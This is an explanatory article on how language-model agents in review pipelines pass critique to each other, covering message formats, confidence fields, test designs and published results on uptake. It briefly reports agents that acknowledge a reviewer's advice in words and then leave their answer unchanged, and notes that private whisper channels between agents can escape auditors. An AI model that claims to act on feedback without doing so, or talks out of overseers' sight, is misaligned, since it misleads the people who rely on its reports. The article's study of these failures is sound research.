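# Passing critique between language-model agents: message design, confidence, reasons and whether reviewers use them

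## What is a structured handoff of critique?

A structured handoff of critique is a message in which one language model passes another a piece of text together with a separate note on what may be wrong with it. Developers use these messages in systems where one model writes a draft, another reviews it and a third revises it. The note may be a bare warning, or it may include a summary of the suspected error, a reason, a source and an estimate of how likely the reviewer is to be right. A fuller note should lead to a better final text, but this depends on three things that are easily confused: whether the note reaches the next model, whether that model changes anything because of it, and whether the change is an improvement.

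### Agents, prompts and pipelines

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one token at a time. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies with a request, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can work with in that request. The model can use only its training and the text in its context window, so a reviewing model can't see what an earlier reviewer found unless the surrounding software includes it in the prompt.

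The word "agent" has a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the strict sense, defining agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model and a tool might be a web search. Work on review systems usually uses the word more loosely. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, borrow a philosophical definition on which an agent acts with intentionality and has some control over its actions. But each agent in their experiment is a call to a model with its own written instructions, and a Python program makes the calls in a fixed order. An earlier Anthropic post distinguishes agents from "workflows", and this fixed sequence looks much more like a workflow. The loose sense is enough for studying critique, because all that matters is that each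 agent has its own instructions and input.

Gosmar and Dahl built a pipeline, or fixed sequence of agents, to reduce hallucination, in which a model presents false or invented content as fact. They gave a front-end agent 310 prompts about imaginary things, such as an underwater kingdom ruled by coral. A second agent rewrote each answer and attached a note on what was doubtful in it, and a third refined the result.

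A handoff is the point where the upstream agent's output becomes the downstream agent's input. Handoffs differ a good deal in how much they preserve. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) covers four common kinds: an intermediate agent writes a summary, and the downstream agent reads only that; an intermediate agent forwards the whole transcript to a separate summariser; the system stores the upstream exchange word for word in a shared memory for later retrieval; or an agent drafts a report directly from the exchange. When the material is summarised, a reviewer's doubt about a detail survives only if the summariser includes it.

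Critique is a statement that something in a text or action is wrong, with or without reasons or a proposed fix. A reviewer can write it into the text itself, as a remark in brackets, or put it in a field of its own. Structured output makes the separate field practical. The developer specifies a set of named fields, usually in a plain-text format called JSON, and the model fills them in:

```json
{
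  "text": "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1932.",
  "summary": "The opening year looks wrong.",
  "reason": "Construction began only in January 1933.",
  "confidence": 0.8
}
```

Everything in this message except the "text" field is critique metadata. The Open Floor Protocol, an open message format for conversational agents, similarly carries the critique in a "whisper" meant for the receiving agent, not the user.

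According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, the feature ensures that no required field is missing unless the model refuses or its reply runs out of room, but the contents can still be wrong. A message with a "reason" field will therefore contain a reason, though it may be a bad one. Developers must make every field required, although they can allow an empty value. If they don't, a reviewer that finds nothing wrong must still write something under "reason". The guide warns that models may hallucinate to fit a schema when the input is unrelated to it. Requiring a reason might similarly lead a reviewer to make one up.

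### Five messages about one date

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1932", and a reviewing agent flags the year as doubtful. The bridge actually opened to pedestrians on 27 May 1937 and to cars the next day, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Opening Fiesta Week*. The table lists five things the reviewer could pass on. The token counts are estimates at four characters per token and cover only what the reviewer adds to the text.

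| What the reviewer passes on | Wording | Extra tokens | What the next agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected text alone | "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937." (in place of the old sentence) | 0 | Check the year as it might check any other claim; it cannot undo a change it has no record of |
| Bare flag | "Opening date suspect." | about 5 | Look up the date, or ignore the flag |
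| Flag with confidence | "Opening date suspect. Confidence: 80%." | about 10 | The same, and decide which of several flags to look into first |
| Short summary | "The opening year, 1932, looks wrong. The bridge probably opened in 1937." | about 18 | Check or adopt the new year, restore the old one, or ignore the note |
| Summary with reason and source | The summary, then: "Construction began on 5 January 1933, so the bridge cannot have opened in 1932. Pedestrians first crossed on 27 May 1937 and cars on 28 May 1937. Source: Golden Gate Bridge District, pages on construction and on the opening week." | about 75 | All of that, and also test the argument, consult the source and correct other sentences that depend on the year |

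Corrected text adds no overhead, and it may be enough when the reviewer is right. It is also the only kind of message the downstream agent cannot set aside, because the correction is part of the text rather than a separate note. But if the reviewer is wrong, the downstream agent receives a false sentence that looks like every other sentence, and it no longer has the original wording.

A bare flag keeps the original wording and directs attention to the right place. But an agent with no search tool and no reliable record of the date can do little with it beyond hedging the sentence. The outcome also depends heavily on the receiver's instructions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of simulated business requests, the agent that acts on a handoff cannot see the full policy record behind it. Under the study's baseline rule, the agent uses a permitted fallback if the handoff contains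 an explicit blocker, but proceeds if it contains only a caveat. Under such a rule, "Opening date suspect" would probably count as a caveat, and 1932 would stay in the text.

Adding a confidence figure helps the downstream agent set priorities, provided that the figure is calibrated, meaning that claims the reviewer marks at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. The figure is also ambiguous. It could be the probability that 1932 is wrong, or that the sentence contains some error. If the reviewer also proposes a year, it could be the probability that 1937 is right. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) hold that a later component cannot interpret an uncertainty signal without also knowing what the signal is about, what decision it serves, where the system makes it available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who is to act on it;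 "Confidence: 80%" gives almost none of this information.

The short summary adds an alternative that the downstream agent can adopt without looking anything up, which is convenient but risky. The full reason adds an argument based on the construction start date, which comes from the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Construction* page. That date rules out 1932, whether or not 1937 is correct, because a bridge cannot open before work on it has begun. An agent that has the argument can also correct related errors, such as a later sentence that puts the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1982. The downstream agent could ask for the argument in a debate, where models argue over several turns, but in a one-way handoff the message has to include everything the agent will need.

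A 75-token note about one error is short, but forty of them on a long document come to 3,000 tokens. The system also processes each note twice, as output when the upstream agent writes it and as input when the downstream agent reads it, and the field names and other packaging add a little more. Gosmar and Dahl cap each note at a 30-word summary and a 200-word explanation, or just over 300 tokens.

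Longer messages can also reduce accuracy. A post by Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as their context grows. It attributes this partly to the model relating every token to every other, so that doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. It advises using the smallest set of informative tokens that will do the job. But the same post describes subordinate agents that return summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to a lead agent, and a reasoned note about one date is tiny by comparison. Length alone is therefore a weak argument against sending reasons, at least where errors are few.

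### Delivery, uptake and benefit

Delivery means the critique reaches the receiver's input, uptake means it changes the receiver's output, and benefit means the change is an improvement. The bridge example shows that a critique can complete an earlier stage without reaching a later one.

A note written by an upstream agent may not even reach the next agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, explains how a developer can make the upstream model supply a reason with a handoff, so that the system can log it. By default the next agent sees the whole conversation, but the developer can filter this history, and one ready-made filter removes all tool calls. Since the toolkit represents the handoff itself as a tool call, that filter would presumably remove the reason too. The log would then contain a good reason to doubt 1932 that the downstream agent never received.

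Delivery can also occur without uptake. For example, the downstream agent might receive the note about 1932, reply that it has taken the concern into account, and return the sentence unchanged. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) found something similar when it paired a solver of mathematics problems with a reviewer. When the solver was required to acknowledge the reviewer's advice in words, the rate at which it neglected critiques rose from 0.488 to 0.792, and the final pass rate fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could follow that instruction without changing its answer. This result comes from one configuration in one kind of task, but it is enough to show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of uptake.

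A downstream agent can use a critique and still give a wrong answer because of a small mistake. The full note about the bridge mentions 1933 as the start of construction, 1937 as the opening and 1932 as the disputed date. If the agent confuses the start of construction with the opening and writes 1933, the note has changed the output without correcting it.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) measured the effect of feedback on models that listed the limitations of research papers, received criticism from a judging model, and tried again. With the small model Llama 3 8B, the feedback raised one measure of coverage by 8.18 but lowered the study's main measure, the coverage of known limitations, by 12.62. The paper attributes this to the model continuing to refine its earlier points when it should have been looking for new ones. GPT-4o mini, the more capable of the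 two, improved after one round of feedback but got worse with repeated rounds. Both models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

The downstream agent may also replace 1932 with 1937 simply because the right date appears many times in its training data. An observer who saw the note delivered and the text corrected would naturally credit the note, even though it contributed nothing. This possibility causes most of the difficulty in interpreting experiments, because experimenters can distinguish the two situations only by comparing the result with that of the same agent working without the note.

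### Why designers want the note, and why it may not help

Gosmar and Dahl argue that a documented handoff spares the next reviewer from starting its review in isolation. The downstream agent would not need to check every claim in the draft to discover that the year is the weak one. This saving is plausible, and it should be greatest when the upstream agent had something the downstream agent lacks, such as a search tool or a source document. But Gosmar and Dahl did not test it by running their third agent without the handoff and comparing the results.

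Gosmar and Dahl also argue that structured, inspectable messages help human auditors, who can go back and read why 1932 became 1937 and which agent proposed the change. Auditors can use this record even if every downstream agent ignores it. However, it contains the reason the upstream agent wrote down, which may not be what led the downstream agent to act. Gosmar and Dahl concede that the inner workings of the proprietary models in their pipeline remain opaque.

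However, a capable reviewer might have found the error unaided. Gosmar and Dahl cite an earlier experiment in which one model wrote a blog post about a nonexistent Danish artist and another model reviewed it. Over 4,900 runs with various pairings, the more advanced models identified the invention almost perfectly, and revision after feedback succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases. The revision figures are encouraging for critique in general, since the writers used the reviewers' feedback. The detection figures are less encouraging for notes between reviewers, because if a reviewer can spot an invented artist from the text alone, a predecessor's note has very little to add. The models in that experiment were Llama 3 70B and versions of GPT-4. Their successors presumably need even less help with errors of this kind, which surely include the wrong opening year for a famous bridge.

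A note can also mislead. The draft might have correctly said that the bridge opened on 27 May 1937, while the reviewer's only source described the next day, when President Roosevelt pressed a telegraph key in the White House to declare the bridge open. The reviewer would then flag the date as a day too early and attach a reason and an official source. The source is genuine and describes the ceremony accurately, but a downstream agent that follows the note will replace the day the public first crossed with the day cars did. Because the note already supplies an answer, the agent has less reason to look up the date than it would with a bare flag, and may not discover that there were two opening days.

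## What does the message contain?

Any of the notes about the bridge could be sent in an Open Floor Protocol message, because the protocol fixes where a note goes and leaves almost everything about its contents to the sender. The protocol comes from the Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, a Linux Foundation project that grew out of the Open Voice Network, so older papers call it OVON. Its developers designed it to let chatbots and voice assistants built by different companies take part in the same conversation, not for review.

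The project's official page, LF AI & Data's *The Open Voice Interoperability Initiative*, describes the protocol as three specifications. The Conversation Envelope is the overall message format, Dialog Events carry the natural-language content, and the Assistant Manifest describes what an agent can do. Sending a critique requires only the envelope and the dialog events.

### The envelope and the whisper

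Gosmar and Dahl print a complete message from their second agent, the reviewer, to their third. Shortened, and with descriptions in place of the actual wording, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "ovon": {
    "schema": { "version": "0.9.3" },
    "conversation": { "id": "conv_1699812834794" },
    "sender": { "from": "address of the reviewer" },
    "events": [
      { "eventType": "utterance",
        "parameters": { "dialogEvent": {
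          "speakerId": "reviewer",
          "features": { "text": { "tokens": [
            { "value": "the rewritten answer" } ] } } } } },
      { "eventType": "whisper",
        "parameters": { "dialogEvent": {
          "speakerId": "reviewer",
          "context": "summary, at most 30 words",
          "features": { "text": { "tokens": [
            { "value": "explanation, at most 200 words" } ] } } } } }
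    ]
  }
}
```

The outer fields give the format version, the conversation and the sender's address. The "events" field lists what the agent is sending. One envelope can hold several events, and this one originally had three: an invitation to join the conversation (omitted from the shortened version), then the utterance and the whisper.

The utterance and the whisper each contain a dialog event, which records the speaker, the time and the words. The words are stored in a list of "tokens", which are not language-model tokens; in this message, a single one holds a whole passage. Gosmar and Dahl's "whisper value" is the "value" field of such a token in the whisper. The rewritten answer is stored in a field of the same name in the utterance, so the field itself does not mark its contents as critique.

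The definition of a whisper is just as general. *Conversational AI Multi-Agent Interoperability* (Gosmar, Dahl and Coin, 2024) describes whispers as "out-of-band utterances" that agents send to help them cooperate, without voicing them in the conversation. In the paper's state diagrams, an agent that receives a whisper starts searching for a response, just as it does when it receives an utterance. Gosmar and Dahl add that a whisper can include instructions for handling an utterance. For example, a travel assistant might whisper the dates of a trip to a hotel assistant so that the user doesn't have to repeat them.

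The protocol itself doesn't mention errors. It supplies a private channel and two text fields. Gosmar and Dahl made errors the subject through the second agent's prompt, where they instructed the agent to produce a rewritten response, a "whisper context" that summarises "hallucination levels" and a "whisper value" that explains the hallucination. They also used the prompt to set word limits for the summary and the explanation. Adopting the protocol therefore doesn't ensure structured critique, because two systems could both comply with it and never exchange a critique.

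The protocol's designers chose this freedom deliberately. In *AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2024) object that KQML, an early agent language, was hard to deploy because it relied on agents sharing assumptions about the concepts they used. They also object that another system, the Open Agent Architecture, forced agents to interpret highly structured representations of meaning. Natural language lets almost any agent join, including a human. But Gosmar, Dahl and Coin concede that agents may interpret natural language with varying accuracy, and this is a problem for critique. A program can sort notes by an error category without further help from a model, but it can't easily determine whether a sentence about missing scientific evidence means that a claim is false or only that it lacks a source.

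Private whispers can also make a system harder to audit. In a workshop version of the same paper, Gosmar, Dahl and colleagues propose that agents should be able to hold private conversations that the user cannot perceive and the convener, the agent that chairs the discussion, cannot read. Under their proposal, the convener can also mute an agent, but a muted reviewer could still whisper to other agents. The claim that auditors can inspect every handoff therefore holds only if the system also logs the private messages. Logging is easy when one Python program makes all the calls, as in Gosmar and Dahl's experiment, and much harder when the agents belong to different companies.

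### What has changed since version 0.9.3

Gosmar and Dahl ran their experiment on version 0.9.3. Version 1.0 followed in May 2025, and Dahl (2026) later announced version 1.1.0 in *Open Voice Interoperability Initiative Releases Open Floor Protocol 1.1.0*. A developer who copies the message above will need to rename some fields. In the 1.0.0 messages shown in *Building Interoperable Agentic AI with the Open Floor Protocol* (Gosmar, 2026), the outer label "ovon" has become "openFloor", "speakerId" has become "speakerUri", and the sender's web address has moved to "serviceUrl".

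The Open Voice Interoperability Initiative's *Class DialogEvent*, documentation for the project's code library, still lists the "context" field as an optional string. The other parts of a dialog event are an identifier, an optional previous identifier, the speaker, the time span and the features. There is no field at this level for confidence, severity or type of error.

The whisper may have changed more. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues proposed letting agents mark an ordinary utterance as private, which would make a separate whisper event unnecessary. *Next Steps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dahl, Attwater and colleagues, 2026) groups the protocol's twelve current events under four headings: learning about capabilities, joining and leaving a conversation, taking and leaving the floor, and utterances. Whispers don't clearly fit under any of them. Agents probably now send private notes as private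 utterances, although the revised version of Gosmar and Dahl's paper still lists the whisper as an event type. The change would make little difference to critique, because a private utterance with a context string can hold the same two pieces of text.

### The Library of Avencord

One of Gosmar and Dahl's 310 prompts is about the lost Library of Avencord, an invented place that supposedly held writings by extraterrestrial visitors. The front-end agent, which was instructed never to add a disclaimer, described a library with elven architecture in a hidden valley and wrote that researchers who studied its texts had reportedly made ground-breaking discoveries. The second agent rewrote this as a legend and sent the rewrite as the utterance.

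The second agent's whisper has two parts. In the 24-word context field, it objects that the front-end agent generated "a large amount of descriptive content" without stating that it was speculative. In the 46-word value field, it reports that the rewritten response keeps the original narrative but makes clear that it is based on legend and rumour, which helps the user understand that the library is fictional.

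Neither field contains quite what Gosmar and Dahl describe. They write that the context carries the estimated hallucination level, but the Avencord context has no number or grade. Its phrase "a large amount" describes how much the front-end agent wrote, not how much of it was false. The most likely cause is the prompt, which asks for "hallucination levels" without specifying whether a level is a percentage, a word such as "high" or a count of false claims. The context in the other message that Gosmar and Dahl print, about an underwater kingdom called Feloria, has no level either. An agent that received several such notes would have no basis for deciding which was the most serious.

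The mismatch in the value field is worse. The prompt asks for an explanation of the hallucination, but the Avencord value describes the rewrite approvingly instead. This is nearly the opposite of a critique, because telling a third reviewer that the text is now clearly speculative gives it a reason to leave the text alone. The Feloria value is much better. In 72 words, the second agent lists the supposed evidence for the kingdom, including ancient maps, eyewitness accounts and anomalous scientific readings, and objects that none of it has concrete scientific support.

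The same prompt therefore produced a reason in one case and a progress report in the other. The order of the fields may have contributed. The prompt lists the rewritten response first, and if the model followed that order, it had just finished the rewrite when it wrote the explanation. Asking for the fault before the rewrite might give better results and would be easy to try.

Both whispers also object to the answer as it stood before rewriting, but the message contains only the rewritten version. The mismatch is clearest in the Feloria message, where the whisper lists maps, eyewitnesses and instrument readings, while the printed utterance is a single sentence that mentions only folklore and unspecified "sources of evidence". A third agent with only this message cannot check whether the objection was fair or whether the rewrite dealt with it, and might apply the objection to the rewritten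 answer. The Feloria whisper attributes the hallucination to "the assistant", and the message gives the same placeholder as the speaker of both the utterance and the whisper. The Avencord context at least names the front-end agent.

Seeing the original Avencord text would have helped the third agent, because it shows that the second agent's objection was only partly fair. The front-end agent had hedged a good deal, writing that the library "was said to be" magnificent and that many believed it to be nothing more than a legend. Its more serious fault was adding invented scholars and researchers, who made the library sound like a subject of real study. Both revisions kept the scholars, and the third agent's final version still credits those "fortunate enough to study these alleged texts" with significant discoveries. A note that quoted the original sentence and pointed out that no such researchers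 exist would have given the third agent something specific to delete. The actual whisper contained only a general complaint about presentation and an assurance that the second agent had already dealt with it.

### Fields in other formats

Other designs divide a critique into more specific parts. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, the critic gives an error category, evidence, advice on how to recover and a verdict. *Double-Checker*, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers, uses critiques made up of an analysis, suggestions and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Agents that vote in a chain may need to pass on only a stance, a confidence figure and a reason. *Adversarial Review* separates disagreement based on evidence from disagreement based only on a concern.

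The Open Floor Protocol's developers have also demonstrated a better critique than the Avencord whisper. In an example from Dahl and colleagues, an agent called Erin, which always gives false answers, tells the user that the Earth has seven moons. A checking agent called Verity then quotes the sentence, gives it a 0.01 likelihood of being factual, and explains that astronomical observations confirm only one natural moon. The critique makes clear which claim it addresses and what the probability refers to. But Verity puts all this in ordinary prose in the shared conversation, so a program would have to extract the 0.01 from a sentence before acting on it. The example is also easy, since almost any current model can correctly state how many moons the Earth has.

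Software developers faced many of the same choices before language models existed. Their analysis tools commonly report suspected faults in an industry-standard format, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF). A SARIF result contains a message and can also include a location in the file, a severity level such as "error" or "warning", and a proposed replacement for the faulty lines. GitHub, which can display these results during code review, also accepts a "precision" label for each rule, which indicates how often that rule's findings are correct. This label is a kind of confidence, but it is based on the rule's record rather than an assessment of the individual finding. A language model that reviews free text has no such fixed rules, but a developer could keep a similar record for each category of error.

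| Format | What the reviewer supplies | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, as Gosmar and Dahl used it | Short summary; longer explanation | Read the reviewer's account, whatever it covers |
| Verity's check | Quoted claim; likelihood that it is factual; reason | Find the claim and test the reason |
| *Steer, Don't Solve* | Error category; evidence; recovery advice; verdict | Sort errors by type and choose a next step |
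| *Double-Checker* | Analysis; suggestions; judgment of correctness | Leave the answer alone if the judgment is favourable |
| Voting chain | Stance; confidence; reason | Weigh one vote against another |
| *Adversarial Review* | Disagreement, marked as evidence-backed or concern-based | Treat a demonstrated fault differently from a worry |
| SARIF | Message; optional location, severity and fix | Go to the faulty line, with the most severe faults first |

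A specific field makes a failure easier to detect, although it does not guarantee useful contents, as the Avencord value shows. A program can reject a critique whose "verdict" is not one of the permitted words, or whose quotation does not appear in the text, but it has no comparable way to detect that a 46-word explanation explains the wrong thing.

### Choosing the fields

The location of the error should come first, because the other fields are of little use to a receiver that can't identify the sentence they concern. A reviewer can give a position, such as the third sentence of the second paragraph, or quote the words. Positions are short, but they become inaccurate once someone edits the text above them. A quotation still works after such edits, and software can search for it, as long as the quoted sentence hasn't changed. In the whisper messages it has changed, so a quotation would have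 to come with the original text or a pointer to it. The identifiers in the current dialog event could probably serve as that pointer, if the system keeps the earlier utterance and lets the receiver retrieve it.

The message needs a separate field for evidence because a reviewer may have looked a claim up or may only find it implausible. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the models' own reasoning. Their second agent could have said at most that it knew of no library called Avencord. That is a good reason for doubt, but it would apply equally to many small libraries that exist. As with a required reason, the developer should allow an empty answer, such as "none checked", so that a receiver with a search tool can see which claims to look up.

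A proposed fix is convenient for the receiver, but it can hide the fact that other fixes were possible. The second agent had at least two ways to fix the Avencord answer. It could keep the story and label it as legend, or it could drop the story and tell the user that no such library is known. These fixes assume different things about what the user wants, so someone could agree about the fault and still prefer the other fix. By sending only a finished rewrite, the second agent made that choice for the third. If the message puts the fault and the fix in separate fields, the receiver can accept the criticism without accepting the fix.

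The whisper's most serious omission is whether the problem is still in the text. A reviewer that has found an error may have corrected it, corrected part of it or left it for someone else. If the error remains, the receiver should fix it. If the reviewer has corrected it, the receiver should check the correction and perhaps look for other sentences that depended on the error. One word would be enough to indicate the error's status.

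Finally, the designer must decide whether to send the original text too. The front-end answer about Avencord is about 190 words long, or roughly 250 tokens, so including it would have added little to the message. Including a long report would double the text that the receiver has to process. According to *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), the cost of a message between agents comes mainly from running the models, not from transmission, and the price can vary by two orders of magnitude depending on the model. Where the receiver is an expensive model, the reviewer could send only the passages it altered, in both versions. A simpler solution is for the reviewer to send the text unchanged, with notes attached, and leave the changes to the last agent. Every note then refers to the version the receiver has, but the system loses whatever the intermediate rewrite would have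 contributed.

Under that arrangement, a note on one sentence of the Avencord answer might look like this:

```json
{
  "quote": "Researchers who were fortunate enough to study the texts",
  "problem": "Presents invented researchers as witnesses to the library.",
  "evidence": "None checked. The reviewer knows of no library of this name.",
  "proposed_fix": "Delete the sentence.",
  "status": "open"
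}
```

At four characters per token, this note is about 70 tokens long, including the field names. The wording of the actual whisper is about 115. A full critique of the answer would need several such notes and would be longer than the whisper, but the receiver could act on each note separately.

The Open Floor Protocol could probably carry this note without changing the specification. A dialog event can have several named features, each with its own content type, and Gosmar, Dahl and Coin allow agents to use structured formats that both understand. The developer could put the note in a feature called "critique" and add a plain sentence in the usual text feature for agents that don't recognise it. The two agents would still have to agree on what "open" means and what counts as evidence. They would then need a small shared vocabulary, which the protocol's designers wanted to avoid, and this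 is easier to arrange inside one company's pipeline than among unrelated agents on a shared floor.

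## How can one tell whether a model used a critique, and what have tests found?

An experimenter can measure a note's effect by giving one receiver the same text several times and changing only the note. Gosmar and Dahl did not run this test.

### Five versions of one handoff

Suppose the text contains the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco opened in 1932". The city is right and the year is wrong. The experimenter runs the receiver on this text five times, once with each of these notes:

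| Version | Note | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No note | None | How often the receiver fixes the error unaided |
| True note | "The opening year, 1932, looks wrong. The bridge probably opened in 1937." | The total effect of the note |
| Empty note of equal length | "A reviewer has read this passage. Please read it carefully before you answer." | The effect of prompting a second look |
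| Note from another text | "The number of moons, seven, looks wrong. The Earth probably has only one." | Whether the note has to fit the text |
| False note | "The city, San Francisco, looks wrong. The bridge is probably in San Diego." | Whether the receiver checks a note before following it |

Comparing results with the true note and with no note shows the change a developer would see after adding notes to a working system, but that change combines several effects. Any note lengthens the prompt and implies that the text deserves another look, which may be enough to make the receiver check the date. The empty note has the same effects but doesn't mention the year. If the true note works better than the empty one, its content accounts for the difference.

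The empty note is an imperfect control because it doesn't sound like criticism. A receiver might become more suspicious of the whole text simply because a reviewer has found a specific fault. The note from another text controls for this because it is a real critique in the same style, but about the wrong text. If the receiver corrects 1932 as often after a note about moons as after a note about the year, the subject of the note makes no difference.

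The false note tests the receiver's judgment. A receiver that changes 1932 to 1937 and also places the bridge in San Diego has applied both notes without checking either. High uptake of true notes is therefore reassuring only if uptake of false notes is much lower. The experimenter should record separately whether the passage named in the note changed and whether the text became more accurate.

These comparisons are necessary because the quality of the final text doesn't show whether the critique was useful. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a capable model may improve a text without following the feedback, and that valid feedback may fail if the model can't carry it out. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation, tests how much a critique's wording matters by varying its tone,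 format and amount of detail while keeping its score, main issue and main recommendation the same. If a model revises differently when only the tone changes, then tone probably also affects its response to any ordinary critique.

All five versions must start from the uncorrected text. If the upstream agent has already changed 1932 to 1937, the receiver has nothing left to fix, so the true note will do no better than no note, even if the receiver follows notes closely. The whisper pipeline has this problem because its second agent sends a rewritten answer along with the whisper. Errors that the receiver always catches unaided cause the same problem. Including some texts with no errors also helps, because a receiver that always changes something will otherwise look better than it is.

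### Counting the texts that changed

Suppose the experimenter has 310 texts, the same as the number of prompts Gosmar and Dahl had, and runs each one with the true note and again without it. In 250 cases the receiver succeeds both times or fails both times, so these cases don't show which condition works better. In 40 cases it fixes the error only with the note, and in 20 only without it.

The 20 cases don't show that the note did harm. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a receiver can fix an error on one run and miss it on the next. A useless note would also produce cases of both kinds, but in roughly equal numbers, about 30 of each. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

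z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 20 / √60 ≈ 2.6

The denominator, about 7.7, is the standard deviation the difference would have if each of the 60 cases were equally likely to go either way. The gap of 20 is about 2.6 standard deviations. If the cases were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time. The note's estimated benefit is 20 texts in 310, or 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 11.3).

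Pairing the runs makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the receiver fixed 150 of the 250 texts whose outcome did not change. Its totals would then be 190 successes with the note and 170 without. Treating these as results from two unrelated groups of texts would give a z of about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96, because the large differences in difficulty between texts would obscure the note's effect. Even the paired test can miss small effects. With 60 texts that differ, the smallest majority that passes the threshold is 38 to 22, a net gain of about 5 percentage points.

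A z of 2.6 still doesn't show that the receiver used the note's content. To test that, the experimenter has to compare the true note with the empty one. If the receiver fixed 31 texts only with the true note and 29 only with the empty one, z would be about 0.26, and the developer might do as well with one standard sentence asking the receiver to read carefully.

### Why a transcript is not enough

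A model can correct an error without mentioning it, so the receiver's output may not show whether it considered the critique, even though reading the output would be the easier test. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. In one case, the model carried an inserted "3 + 4 = 6" through its reasoning to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct answer, $18.

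On grade-school mathematics problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested gave the right answer while leaving the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. To check whether the models had memorised the answers or were ignoring the corrupted reasoning and solving the problem again, the researchers used new, unpublished problems, hid the question, and required the answer to begin "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in each test.

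Another model, Qwen3-4B, corrected itself openly in 42.7% of cases on the same problems and silently in 20.1%. A reader who relied on visible corrections would therefore badly underestimate how often the DeepSeek models in particular correct themselves. But the experiment tested how models handle errors in their own reasoning, not notes from another agent, and when nobody had inserted an error, models made silent corrections in at most 1.9% of cases. The experiment shows that silent correction is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often a reviewer silently adopts a colleague's note.

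Researchers with access to a model's internal activations may be able to detect some of these corrections. Phan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations recorded while the models wrote their final answers. Runs with silently corrected errors and normal runs both ended in the right answer, but the classifier separated them almost perfectly. Developers who use a proprietary model through an online service usually can't apply this method because they receive only the model's text.

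A transcript can also mislead in the opposite direction, as with the solver in *Precise but Uncoupled* that acknowledged advice and then neglected it. Both problems affect surveys that classify failures from transcripts. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. In the October 2025 version, agents ignoring another agent's input account for 1.90% of failures. The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so 1.90% is a share of the labelled failures, not of runs or messages, and it can't show that agents nearly always use what they receive. It also covers every kind of input, not just critique. And an agent that accepts a note in words and then does something else might well count under a different type, a mismatch between reasoning and action, which accounts for 13.2%.

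*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) matches this "ignored input" category to one of its own, in which an agent delegates work and doesn't integrate the result. Its taxonomy covers agents that serve different people and keep private information, so the failure isn't limited to systems with a shared workspace. Neither taxonomy can replace comparing a model's output with and without the note.

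### Feedback from a grader who knows the answer

Controlled tests of uptake have mostly used feedback from graders, users or software rather than a fellow reviewer. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models feedback from a grader that had the correct answer, which should be the easiest kind of critic to learn from. A solver attempted a problem, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again up to ten times with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended reasoning.

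Seven of the nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro) or on advanced science (GPQA). The other two were five-digit multiplication and a variant that applied the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic to ordinary numbers.

Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. In the simplest, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the solver saw the correct answer, with a worked solution where one existed, and wrote comments on its own attempt. In the third, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the comments from the same information. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the comments.

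Detailed feedback helped Llama 4 Maverick much more than being told only that its answer was wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, it reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, which was 26.7 points higher, or eight of the 30 problems. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, which was 10.6 points higher. These tests are similar to comparing a true note with an empty one, although "the answer is wrong" does carry some information.

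Even so, every solver levelled off below its target, which Jiang and colleagues define as the accuracy of an ideal solver that fully used the feedback. The best solvers stayed 15% to 25% below it on AIME and 3% to 8% below on GPQA. In the modified multiplication task, no model got above 20%. Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that both versions of Claude 3.7 still made on their last attempt at four of the tasks. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to the solver failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels.

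Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but some of it could be inability, since a solver may accept that its third step is wrong and still not know how to correct it. Inability explains the multiple-choice results less well. An MMLU question has four options, so a solver could reach the right answer by its fourth attempt just by crossing off each rejected one. But the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after the feedback had rejected them.

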